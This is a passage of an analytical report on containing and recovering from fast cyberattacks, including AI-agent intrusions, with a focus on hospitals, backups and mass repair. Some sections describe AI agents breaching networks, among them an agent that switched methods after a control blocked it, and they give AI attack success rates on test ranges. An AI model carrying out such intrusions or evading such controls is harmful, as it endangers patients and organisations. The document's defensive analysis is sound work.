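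In the simulation, each infected machine tried 10 random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 20 minutes. The simplest defence, blocking all traffic from machines known to be infected, contained the worm only if it reacted within 20 minutes. This follows from the epidemic condition, because a machine cut off sooner infects fewer than one other on average. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine.

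Blocking messages that contained the worm's code worked better than blocking addresses. Once one machine had detected the worm, every participant could recognise all later copies, so a reaction time of up to two hours was enough. Against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, keeping the infection to 10% required a reaction within three minutes when blocking addresses, but within 18 minutes when blocking content. This advantage disappears if the worm keeps changing its code, and AI agents that vary their methods as they go are probably closer to that case.

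Those figures assume that everyone takes part. With a two-hour reaction time and 75% of customer networks filtering, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But a worm ten times faster than Code Red infected at least 18% of machines even when the 100 largest providers filtered and reacted in under a second. These providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%. The need for such wide cooperation also makes it harder to contain an AI that has copied itself around the world, which a later section covers.

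In January 2003 the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, spread much faster than the simulated worms. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 in total, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute, so by the epidemic condition, blocking would have contained the worm only if machines were blocked within about nine seconds of infection.

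Administrators began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. They were lucky that the worm used a network port few essential services needed. If it had used the port that carries web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

A hospital owns its network, so it can block all connections by default and allow only those it needs. Doing the same across the internet would require persuading thousands of organisations.

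### How quickly intruders move on

Worms like Slammer exploit one flaw automatically, while most intruders have to work out where to go next. The security industry measures intruders' speed as breakout time, the period between first access and movement to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes in its previous annual report and 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report. CrowdStrike's sample covers only criminal intrusions that it observed, which may differ from intrusions in general.

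Columbus (2026) reported in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike is abandoning the metric because AI agents leave too little time between entry and movement for it to be useful. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. If "dozens" means 30, this is the fifty-fold speed-up in the examples above.

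In one case CrowdStrike described, an attacker used AI agents to compromise at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. Security controls inside one of them blocked an agent's first attempt, but this delayed it by only 29 seconds because another route was open. The agent switched to another method and targeted the directory server, and within another 17 minutes it had extracted five sets of password data from that server.

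Other reports also describe fast attacks. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intruder who planted hidden remote-control programs on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes. Whole intrusions take longer. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a case in which AI agents helped an attacker do what would usually take weeks. Investigators publish cases like these because they are striking, so the cases show what is possible but are weak evidence of what is typical.

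### Tests with AI attackers

*Incalmo* (2025) found that the best AI attack systems at the start of 2025 had very limited success on networks of several machines. Models have since completed long attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Mythos Preview version also completed AISI's other range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

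The networks were small and undefended, and the models started inside them, so the results show little about how well barriers hold. They suggest why adding barriers might work, though. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 60% chance of completing all 32 would mean about a 98.4% chance of success at each one. If barriers lowered that to 90%, the whole attack would succeed only about 3% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because a model that fails at one can try another route.

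Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested that difference by adding AI defenders. In one set of experiments, the attacker had an hour to capture marker files planted on the machines of two networks. The defenders restricted logins and blocked connections to strengthen the machines.

| Defence | Files captured, 6 machines | Files captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| A defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
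| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A chokepoint contains an intruder only if every route passes through it, so defending a single machine at a supposed bottleneck achieved little. In the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used an identical server next to it. The larger network had ten such servers, so blocking one left nine others open to the attacker.

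Ten machines in the undefended 30-machine network were databases in a separate segment, which the attacker could enter only through one unusual connection on another machine. It never found the connection, and all ten databases survived the hour. This is encouraging but weak evidence for segmentation, because a hidden entrance protects only until somebody finds it. None of these experiments compared the same network with and without its segments, so they do not show how much segmentation contributes on its own.

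Most of the research team works for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others work for the firm that supplied the more realistic ranges. The team ran each experiment only a few times, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Containment without waiting for a person

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, published the timing of its response to an attack in September 2026. Columbus reports that AI agents carried out most of the intrusion. The institute detected it after 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response, and needed another nine hours to contain it. The delay came from people deciding what to do. A hospital with a security team on duty should respond faster, because the institute's volunteers had to assemble in person.

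In the range experiments, software made the decision. In a scenario with a healthcare provider and a government agency, an AI defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block but did not take over any of the 15 machines.

That result overstates the defender's ability, because the defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator access to every machine, and the network was already hard to enter. When a smaller model took over the defence, it put firewall rules on the wrong machine, yet the attacker still captured nothing, mainly because passwords were strong and the servers limited login attempts. With no defender, the attacker had captured only three to eight machines in sessions of four to eleven hours. Containment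 in 48 minutes is slower than the average breakout time in CrowdStrike's sample, but it succeeded here because the existing barriers kept the attacker out long enough.

Where those barriers were missing, fast detection did not help. In the simulated company, the smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, roughly six times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 in the same role. But it never changed the monitoring system's factory passwords, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

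Opus 4.6 did better as a defender there, limiting the loss to six machines and tripling the time the attacker needed, to about 12 hours. It changed every password in the directory, but the monitoring system recorded the commands that made the changes. The attacker logged in to that system with its default password, read an administrator's new password, and took over the directory anyway.

Automated containment can act before a person does, but in these tests it mostly worked when existing barriers had slowed the attacker. Fixed rules could disconnect a machine much faster than an AI agent that studies the evidence first, but they would also make more mistakes.

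### Exceptions, old networks and false alarms

Exceptions undo segmentation, as the monitoring system in the simulated company illustrates. Security staff need to watch every segment, so the system had connections into all of them, and the attacker used it to run commands across the network. Backup servers, software-update services and remote access for equipment suppliers create the same problem in a hospital. Each exception has a sensible reason, but each raises the chance that losing one segment leads to losing another. The single defender that protected all 30 machines for a few dollars in computing had administrator access to every one of them, so an intruder who captured it would need no other route.

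Some exceptions are accidental. AISI used AI models over two weeks to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors. The models found a previously unknown error in its cloud system that allowed attackers to impersonate other users. An intruder can use such an error to get through a barrier by posing as someone it is supposed to admit.

Many older networks are flat, meaning that every machine can contact every other. A hospital with a flat network counts as one segment in the segment calculation. In 2017 the NotPetya malware crippled the shipping company Maersk by spreading through a network with few internal barriers. Dividing a flat network is slow because staff first have to learn which machines depend on each other. An old scanner may rely on a connection that nobody documented, and blocking that connection could halt the radiology department.

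The drawback of automatic isolation is that it also disconnects healthy machines. Suppose software checks each of the hospital's 2,000 machines once a day and wrongly flags one healthy machine in a thousand, so it disconnects about two healthy machines a day. If an intruder takes over a machine once every ten days and the software always detects it, 20 of every 21 disconnected machines are healthy.

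Reacting faster makes it harder to avoid disconnecting machines by mistake. Checking every minute instead of every day means 1,440 times as many checks. If the errors are independent, limiting wrong disconnections to two a day would require an error rate below one in a million per check. The hospital could let software isolate office computers automatically and require a person's approval for medical equipment, but the equipment would then be exposed until that person responded.

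The range experiments measured how many files the defenders protected, not whether the machines could still do their jobs. On the 30-machine network, the successful defenders kept the attacker out by rejecting almost all incoming connections, which made every server unreachable. In a hospital, that would also cut off the patient records system. One defender locked itself out of the machine it was protecting because it blocked all connections before allowing its own. In the simulated company, the smaller model disabled password logins on its own computer without setting up another way in, which left the network without a defender for the rest of the exercise.

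An intruder who understands the rules can also cause the hospital's own software to disconnect healthy machines by making them look infected, without breaking into any of them.

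## Keeping essential services running while systems are down

When an intruder encrypts a machine or the defenders disconnect it, the people who used it have to manage without it. Engineers prepare for this through graceful degradation. They rank an organisation's functions by how quickly harm builds up once each one stops. In a hospital, emergency care ranks above cancer treatment, which can pause for a day or so, and cancer treatment ranks above payroll, which can wait for weeks. The engineers then decide which functions to drop first, give each essential one a backup way of working, and rehearse switching to it.

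A fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces. Suppose a hospital's computers are down 1% of the time, and its paper fallback fails 5% of the time staff need it. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.05% of the time. If half of all computer outages also disable the fallback, that rises to about 0.5%. Fallbacks often share parts with the systems they replace. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and 184 Reddit posts about attacks on healthcare. Along with their computers, staff lost phones, pagers, door-entry systems and the online instructions for treating urgent conditions.

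### Ways of running with less

| Mode | In the hospital | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shedding load | Ambulances go elsewhere; routine operations wait | Whether others can take the work, or it can wait |
| Running on stale data | Nurses use last night's printed drug list | How fast the information changes |
| Manual operation | Staff write notes on paper and carry test results by hand | The number, skill and stamina of the staff |
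| Safe shutdown | Radiotherapy stops | The harm that stopping does |

Hospitals do not always cut services in the order planners would choose. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread ransomware, which encrypts data and demands payment for the key, through the English health service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that planned admissions fell by 9% at infected hospitals and emergency admissions by 4%. In the US attacks described below, the fall in admissions came entirely from unplanned cases, and ambulance arrivals dropped by 26%. Nearby hospitals absorbed almost all the displaced emergency visits. Relying on other hospitals works less well in the countryside, where the closest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away than in cities.

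Stale data is dangerous because it looks the same as fresh data. If a fifth of patients change medication each day, a printed drug list is wrong for a fifth of them after one day and about half after three. Manual operation avoids this problem but needs many more people. At Johnson Memorial, a US hospital, staff went back to pen and paper and sent runners between departments, as KFF Health News reported in *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*.

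Safe shutdown suits functions that are more dangerous to run without information than to stop. Radiotherapy, for example, splits a course of treatment into many small doses, and staff who have lost the record of earlier doses cannot safely give the next one. Other processes cannot be stopped quickly and safely. If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal solidifies in its cells.

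### Power restored by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors within 30 minutes of each other. They used the companies' own remote controls to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

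The control systems took far longer to recover. The intruders had wiped computers and corrupted the devices that linked substations to the control rooms, so staff could not immediately return to remote operation. NDTV reported that the sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later. The outage lasted only an evening for customers because the companies still had breakers with hand controls and crews who knew how to use them.

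### Factories and shops on paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company isolated its plants and switched to manual operation wherever it could. Its smelters relied more on manual work but kept output close to normal. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for individual customers was disrupted most, probably because it depends on a constant flow of order data. A week after the attack, most of that division was back to 70–80% of normal production, but the unit making building systems had almost stopped. Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 550–650 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $65–75 million) in the first half of the year.

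The British retailer Marks & Spencer had a similar experience after an attack in April 2025, when it kept its shops open but stopped taking online orders for 46 days. In the half-year results that followed, online sales of clothing and homeware were down about 43%, while in-store sales of the same goods were down about 3%. Food stayed on the shelves, with some gaps, but managing stock by hand added waste and transport costs. The company expected the attack to reduce its annual profit by around £300 million before insurance and savings.

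Both companies could suspend part of their business and make up some of the loss later, but a health service can safely suspend less of its work.

### Ireland's health service in 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) discovered ransomware on its network in the early hours of 14 May 2021. To contain it, the HSE switched off its entire network, including systems the attackers had not encrypted. The Comptroller and Auditor General (2022) reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* that the attack left some hospitals' own systems largely intact, and that the main problem for these hospitals was the loss of national systems.

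Staff turned to pen and paper, mobile phones, analogue lines and fax machines. X-ray machines still worked, but doctors could not look up earlier images or send new ones to other hospitals. Five centres stopped radiotherapy, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. More than half of Ireland's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments.

The HSE had emergency plans for severe weather, pandemics, accidents and terrorism, according to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). All of these bring a surge of patients, and the planners assumed that the HSE's infrastructure would still be available to treat them. Nobody had drawn up a ranked list of clinical systems, so the response teams could not begin with the most important ones.

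Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a decryption key after six days. One month after the attack, about half the applications were running again. After 130 days, the HSE had restored 1,075 of 1,087.

### Deaths during hospital outages

The best evidence that a temporary outage can do permanent harm is a US working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. It links 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Patient numbers fell by 17–25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

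To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted. These patients are sicker on average than those who have already gone home, so the researchers measured the gap in death rates between the two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the same gap at comparison hospitals. They used two sets of comparison hospitals. One was unattacked hospitals in the same state but a different local market, and the other was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

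Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published a revised version in an economics journal. It narrows the same-state group to hospitals that resemble the attacked ones.

| Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths, working paper | Rise in deaths, published version | 95% interval, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, no attack | 0.77 percentage points | 1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 points |
| Attacked later | 1.2 points | 1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 points |

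About 3.7% of patients in the sample died in hospital, so the published figures are a relative rise of 34–38%. The estimate barely changes when Neprash and colleagues adjust for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, which makes it less likely that attacked hospitals simply had sicker patients. It does depend on the comparison group, since the working paper's estimate of 0.77 points was only marginally significant. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the published same-state estimate to 1.15 points and widens its confidence interval enough to include zero.

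Straw and colleagues report that 69 to 76 Medicare patients died as a result over the six years, or about one a month. SecureWorld (2024) reported an earlier estimate of 42 to 67. The published figures imply that about 5,400 patients were exposed, so statistical uncertainty alone allows for about 20 to 120 deaths. None of these figures includes patients with other insurance.

The working paper also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the extra hospital deaths may have been people who would otherwise have died at home a few weeks later. Even so, McGlave and colleagues found larger effects in the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, and among Black patients, at about 2.2 points. If the outages were causing the deaths, one would expect a larger effect where disruption was worse.

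Other studies have found no effect on mortality. Ghafur and colleagues saw no difference in emergency-department deaths during WannaCry, although they called mortality a crude measure of harm. Hospitals averaged 0.3 such deaths a day, with a margin of error of 0.1 either way, so the data could not rule out an increase of up to about a third. The study also did not count deaths on the wards, and a researcher had stopped the worm on its first day. Zhao and colleagues also found no difference when they compared whole years with and without an attack at a trauma centre, but an annual average can hide a rise lasting only a few weeks.

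Averages over all patients can also hide harm to a small group. Neprash and colleagues found no rise in deaths at hospitals near an attacked one. But a study of cardiac arrests at such hospitals, summarised by Straw and colleagues, found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during an attack. Cardiac arrest patients are a tiny share of admissions, and a delay of minutes can be decisive for them. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients.

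### What comes back after the computers

Restoring the computers does not undo deaths or other losses that occurred while they were down. In Ireland, staff had to type in months of paper notes and match temporary patient numbers to existing records. PwC found this work still under way in December 2021, and the HSE told the state auditor that some data was irretrievable. Straw and colleagues describe five Irish cancer patients whose tumours had time to regrow while their radiotherapy was interrupted. After an attack in New Zealand, the number of people waiting four months for planned surgery rose by 25%.

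Postponed work also takes a long time to clear. Suppose a hospital using paper records manages 80% of its usual work for three weeks, and can do 5% more than usual once its systems return. The backlog is 4.2 days' work, which takes 12 weeks to clear. With no spare capacity, the backlog shrinks only if patients give up or go elsewhere. Some of the harm appears only after the waiting list is back to normal, because a missed scan may have let a cancer spread in the meantime.

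### How fallbacks decay

PwC observed that the parts of Ireland's health service best able to keep treating patients were those still using paper records. Replacing paper makes ordinary care faster and safer, but it removes the fallback unless someone maintains it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work through which operators build their skill, then leaves them to handle the unusual cases where they need that skill most. Hydro could still call on people who had learned their jobs before automation, and retired workers came back to help at some plants. A later section covers the same problem in societies that hand essential work to AI.

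Staff turnover makes the decline easy to underestimate, because a shift can have nobody who has worked on paper while many others in the hospital still remember how. Suppose everyone in a hospital knows how to work on paper when it installs electronic records. Each year 15% of staff leave, and none of their replacements learn the old method. If a ward has eight people on a shift, the chance that none of them has worked on paper is about 1% after five years, 17% after ten and 48% after fifteen.

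*Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a 2025 review, describes a trauma centre where trainee surgeons who were competent with digital systems struggled to adapt to manual ones. Senior surgeons had to teach them during the emergency, and the effects on the trainees lasted two months.

Supplies can also run out. A 400-bed hospital that uses 25 sheets per patient per day needs 10,000 sheets daily, so a stock of 50,000 forms lasts five days. New equipment may also lack a manual mode. If Ukraine's distributors had replaced their breakers with models that only a computer could operate, sending out crews would not have restored power. At a hospital in Dax, France, staff had to cancel operations because the software that tracked sterilised instruments was down and they could not verify that the instruments were safe.

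Running each ward on paper for one day a year would teach new staff the paper procedures and reveal missing forms. It would also cause some of the delays and errors of a real outage, so hospitals are tempted to rehearse on a quiet afternoon with the computers still on.

### How long people can keep going

A one-day drill cannot show whether a hospital could manage for a month, so the best evidence on endurance comes from real outages. These records show only how long organisations had to keep going, and some may have been able to continue longer. Ukraine's distributors worked under constraints for more than two months, but they had already restored power. Patient numbers at US hospitals returned to normal within three weeks, though some of their systems may still have been down.

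Some evidence suggests that care worsens as an outage continues. In one study covered by Straw and colleagues, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure sores in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. Pressure sores develop when staff do not move patients often enough, so the rise may mean that nurses were overstretched. The true rate of harm may be higher, because hospitals usually record such incidents on the computers that the attack has disabled.

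PwC advises organisations to prepare manual workarounds for a total loss of IT lasting up to several weeks. Several weeks would have been too short for Ireland's hospitals, because the Health Service Executive (HSE) had decrypted only 47% of its servers a month after the ransomware attack.

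## Restoring systems from backups, one victim or thousands at a time

Ireland's health service found that getting the data back is only one step in restoration. Staff must also decide which copies to trust, rebuild the machines that will hold the data, and reconnect everything in an order that works.

### The order of work

Planners set two recovery targets. The recovery time objective is the longest that a service may stay down. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent work, measured in time, that the organisation accepts losing. If a hospital copies its patient records at 2 a.m. every night and a disk fails at 6 p.m., staff lose 16 hours of entries. To lose no more than an hour's work, the hospital would have to copy the records every hour.

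Both targets assume that the latest copy is good. After an attack, the hospital first has to choose a backup made before the intruder changed anything. If the intruder was inside for three weeks, that could mean losing three weeks of records. Staff can reduce the loss by reinstalling programs from the suppliers' originals and taking only the data from last night's backup, because intruders mostly hide in programs and settings. Restoring a whole machine from that backup could let the intruder back in.

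Attackers who destroy evidence make it harder to tell which backups predate the break-in. The British Library lost most of its online systems to a ransomware gang in October 2023. According to the Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024), investigators traced the intruders back to the night of 25 October, more than two days before staff lost access to the network. Because of the damage to its servers, the Library doubts that anyone will ever establish exactly when they entered.

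Staff then rebuild the identity system, usually the directory of accounts. Servers check logins against it, so without it technicians cannot sign in to repair other machines, and restored applications cannot verify their users. They next restore shared services such as storage, databases and network addressing, then the applications that rely on them. Finally, staff check the data before anyone uses it.

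Extra people shorten this sequence less than one might expect. Suppose the directory takes three days to restore, then shared services take two, the patient records system four and the data checks two. The records system comes back after 11 days, even if 40 more technicians restore other applications in parallel. Cutting two days from the directory work brings every later service back two days sooner.

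Recovery time also depends on the amount of data. Copying 200 terabytes takes 18.5 days over a one-gigabit-per-second link and 44 hours over a link ten times faster. A hospital that tests its backups by restoring a single file will not learn how long a full restore takes.

Staff can check the data by comparing each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, with one recorded earlier. Where no fingerprint exists, they can compare a sample of the data with paper records. If one record in 1,000 is corrupt, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one corrupt record. At that rate, a hospital with 500,000 records would have about 500 corrupt ones, which staff would then have to find.

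### Copies an intruder cannot reach

A victim with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom, so ransomware gangs look for the backups before they encrypt anything. Malware built for sabotage also attacks backups. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the 2017 NotPetya attack, said the malware's designers built it to destroy online backups, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019).

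Many organisations copy data continuously to a second machine, which protects them if the first one breaks. But if an intruder encrypts the original, the system copies the encrypted version within seconds. Adding more copies gives no extra protection against an intruder who can open them all with the same administrator's password.

An offline copy avoids this because it is connected only while staff update it. A drive that they plug in for two hours a week is exposed about 1.2% of the time, so malware that strikes at a random moment is unlikely to reach it. A patient intruder can wait for the connection, so the hospital should alternate between two drives and never connect both at once.

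An immutable copy stays connected, but the storage system prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting it before a set date. The copy also preserves any damage already in the data. If a hospital keeps 30 daily copies and an intruder has been quietly altering records for 31 days, every copy contains altered records. Keeping one copy a month for a year would give the hospital an older version to compare.

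Backups do not prevent data theft. The British Library's attackers used the Library's own administration tools to make backup copies of 22 databases, then stole the copies. When the Library did not pay the ransom, they published data from the roughly 600 gigabytes of files they had stolen.

### How a power cut in Lagos saved Maersk

NotPetya spread in June 2017 through M.E.Doc, accounting software used by companies doing business in Ukraine. Powell said it did most of its damage to Maersk within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and every online copy of the directory. Maersk had kept several copies in case one failed, but had never considered losing them all at once.

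Adam Banks, who led Maersk's response to NotPetya, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. He said the company's data had largely survived on systems the malware could not infect, but the index to the backups was on an infected server, and the office phones ran over the failed network.

A 48-hour power cut had taken the directory server in Lagos, Nigeria, offline before the malware could reach it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected both the administrator and the drive. Banks estimated that the drive saved up to four weeks. Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reported that Powell later concluded "there is no such thing as online backup any more".

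Microsoft could decrypt the infected computers, but only one at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild them from a clean image. He believed this saved another eight to ten days. The consultancies Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 people to help his technology staff of 2,000, and he borrowed cloud engineers from companies that the attack had missed. Sales staff learned to set up computers. A plan to send the clean image to offices on USB sticks failed at first because no shop had enough sticks.

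Maersk's chairman said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to IT Pro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. That is one PC every 19 seconds. But Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for rebuilding all of the company's technology, and Banks said that the business took three months to come fully back online. These accounts measure different milestones, so a claim that a company recovered in ten days means little unless it specifies what was working by then.

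Estimates of the cost also differ. Maersk told investors that the attack reduced its profit by $250–300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, without counting lost revenue.

### Data with nowhere to go

The British Library had the opposite problem. It had secure copies of its digital collections and their catalogue data, but the attackers had destroyed many of the servers needed to run them. In December 2023, about two months after the attack, the Library confirmed that it had usable backups. It expected to finish rebuilding the infrastructure in mid-April 2024 and to restore systems and data in stages after that.

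Old software caused the longest delays. Suppliers no longer supported some systems, and others could not run on modern, secure servers. The main library system, which handled cataloguing, access to the collections and interlibrary loans, could not return in its old form. The Library concluded that such systems are "extremely hard to restore". Its finance and payroll systems ran in the cloud and kept working normally.

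The British Library restored a searchable catalogue after 11 weeks, but progress then slowed. According to *Key resilience lessons* by Databarracks, a company that sells recovery services, the recovery programme overran its planned end in July 2025 and costs reached at least £7 million. That November, the Library wrote in *Restoring our services* (2025) that it was still rebuilding its infrastructure "from the bottom up". Only in April 2026 could readers again use its premises to view electronic legal deposit material, the e-books and journals that publishers must give the Library by law (*Electronic legal deposit material available*, British Library, 2026). The national libraries of Wales and Scotland provided access in the meantime.

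Nevada's state government recovered much faster from a ransomware attack in August 2025. It restored its services within four weeks without paying a ransom and recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, a summary of the state's after-action report by the governor's press secretary, Josh Meny (2025). The remaining data was not needed to restore services. Meny credited plans and supplier contracts that the state had prepared in advance. The state has reason to stress what went well in its own recovery, but preparing contracts is sensible, since a victim that starts negotiating after an attack loses days before outside help arrives.

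| Victim | What was working again | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Directory of accounts | 9 days |
| Maersk | 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | 10 days |
| Maersk | Whole business | 3 months |
| Nevada | Statewide services | 28 days |
| British Library | Searchable catalogue | 11 weeks |
| British Library | Electronic legal deposit, on the premises | 29 months |

Powell aims to restore a directory within 24 hours, because without the directory "you can't repair anything else". Maersk took nine days, even with the hard drive brought from Lagos.

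### How many victims recover fully

Companies that suffer famous attacks may be unusual, so surveys give a better idea of typical outcomes. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), published in April, surveyed more than 900 security leaders. About 90% were confident that they could recover from an incident within their recovery time objectives. But among organisations where ransomware had encrypted data or disrupted operations, only 28% recovered all their data, and 44% recovered less than three quarters of it. On average, these organisations recovered 72% of their data.

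Veeam sells backup software, so it benefits if companies doubt their ability to recover. The 28% also describes only the respondents who suffered such an attack, far fewer than 900. If there were 150 of them, sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points either way.

Losing some data can matter less than Veeam's 28% figure suggests. Nevada restored its services with 90% of its data, yet would fall outside that 28%. A hospital that lost its list of drug allergies would be worse off than Nevada, even if it recovered 99% of its files.

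Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports more encouraging recovery times. Sophos, which sells security products, commissioned a survey of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries, each with 100 to 5,000 employees, that ransomware had hit in the previous year. The survey ran from January to March. Of these organisations, 55% had fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month, while 3% took more than three months.

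Those figures include the 41% of victims that stopped the attack before it encrypted anything. If all of these recovered within a week, only about 24% of the other victims did, and about 71% recovered within a month. The true shares are higher if some victims that stopped the attack took longer. Sophos asked how long recovery took, whereas Veeam asked how much data came back, and an organisation may consider itself fully recovered without some old files.

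Among the 1,214 organisations whose data attackers encrypted, 66% restored from backups and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Only 2% recovered nothing, so at least 16% must have used both methods. Some may have done so because their backups covered only part of the encrypted data.

Veeam found that 40% of victims with rising security budgets recovered all their data, compared with 16% of other victims. Veeam cautions that this is a correlation, and richer or better-run organisations may both raise budgets and recover well. Testing is a more direct way to find problems. One large company told Veeam that a board member discovered during an exercise that the company could not recover.

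### A queue of a thousand victims

Maersk could hire 10,000 outsiders because most companies did not need them. Powell estimated that NotPetya damaged about 600 companies. If 100 of them had each needed as many outsiders as Maersk, they would have needed a million in total.

Suppose an attack disables 1,000 organisations, and 50 specialist teams can each restore one organisation a week. The last victims recover at the end of week 20, and the average wait is 10.5 weeks. An attacker with AI agents could hit 10,000 organisations almost as easily as 1,000. The last victims would then wait 200 weeks, or nearly four years, even though the damage to each organisation is the same.

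The order of repair also matters. If 100 of the 1,000 victims are hospitals and the teams start with them, every hospital is back within two weeks. If half the victims need half a week of a team's time and the other half need a week and a half, the total work is unchanged, and the last victim is still restored in week 20. But the average wait is eight weeks if the teams do the short jobs first and 13 weeks if they start with the long ones. Somebody has to decide whether to help the most victims quickly or the most important ones first, and victims that pay for private help may not accept the decision.

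The queue takes longer to clear if attacks continue. If 25 new victims join each week, the teams shorten the queue by only 25 a week, and clearing it takes 40 weeks. If 50 join each week, the queue never shrinks. Unlike repair capacity in the rate model, the number of teams does not grow with the number of victims, so the queue keeps growing once attacks outpace repairs.

Organisations that are prepared to restore their own systems shorten the wait for those that need outside help. If 600 of the 1,000 victims have offline backups and rehearsed plans and need no outside team, the last of the other 400 recovers in week eight.

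### Mass repair without an enemy

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many critical services used CrowdStrike's software, so the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

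The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how mass repair goes under good conditions. Engineers knew the cause and the fix, the data was intact, and no intruder was working against them. The main obstacle was that many machines crashed before they could download a corrected file, so a person had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person.

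But organisations could work in parallel because each had its own staff. A hospital with 2,000 affected machines and ten technicians would need 50 hours of work from each technician. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reported within days that a significant number of machines were running again, while TechTarget described disruption continuing into the following week.

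An attack on as many machines would take longer to repair. Deleting one file would not make a machine trustworthy again, so staff would have to wipe and rebuild each one, and the attacker could strike again in the meantime. If rebuilding took two hours per machine instead of 15 minutes, the same ten technicians would need ten working weeks. They could shorten this by rebuilding many machines at once over the network, if the network and the directory still worked.

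### Repairs that wait for each other

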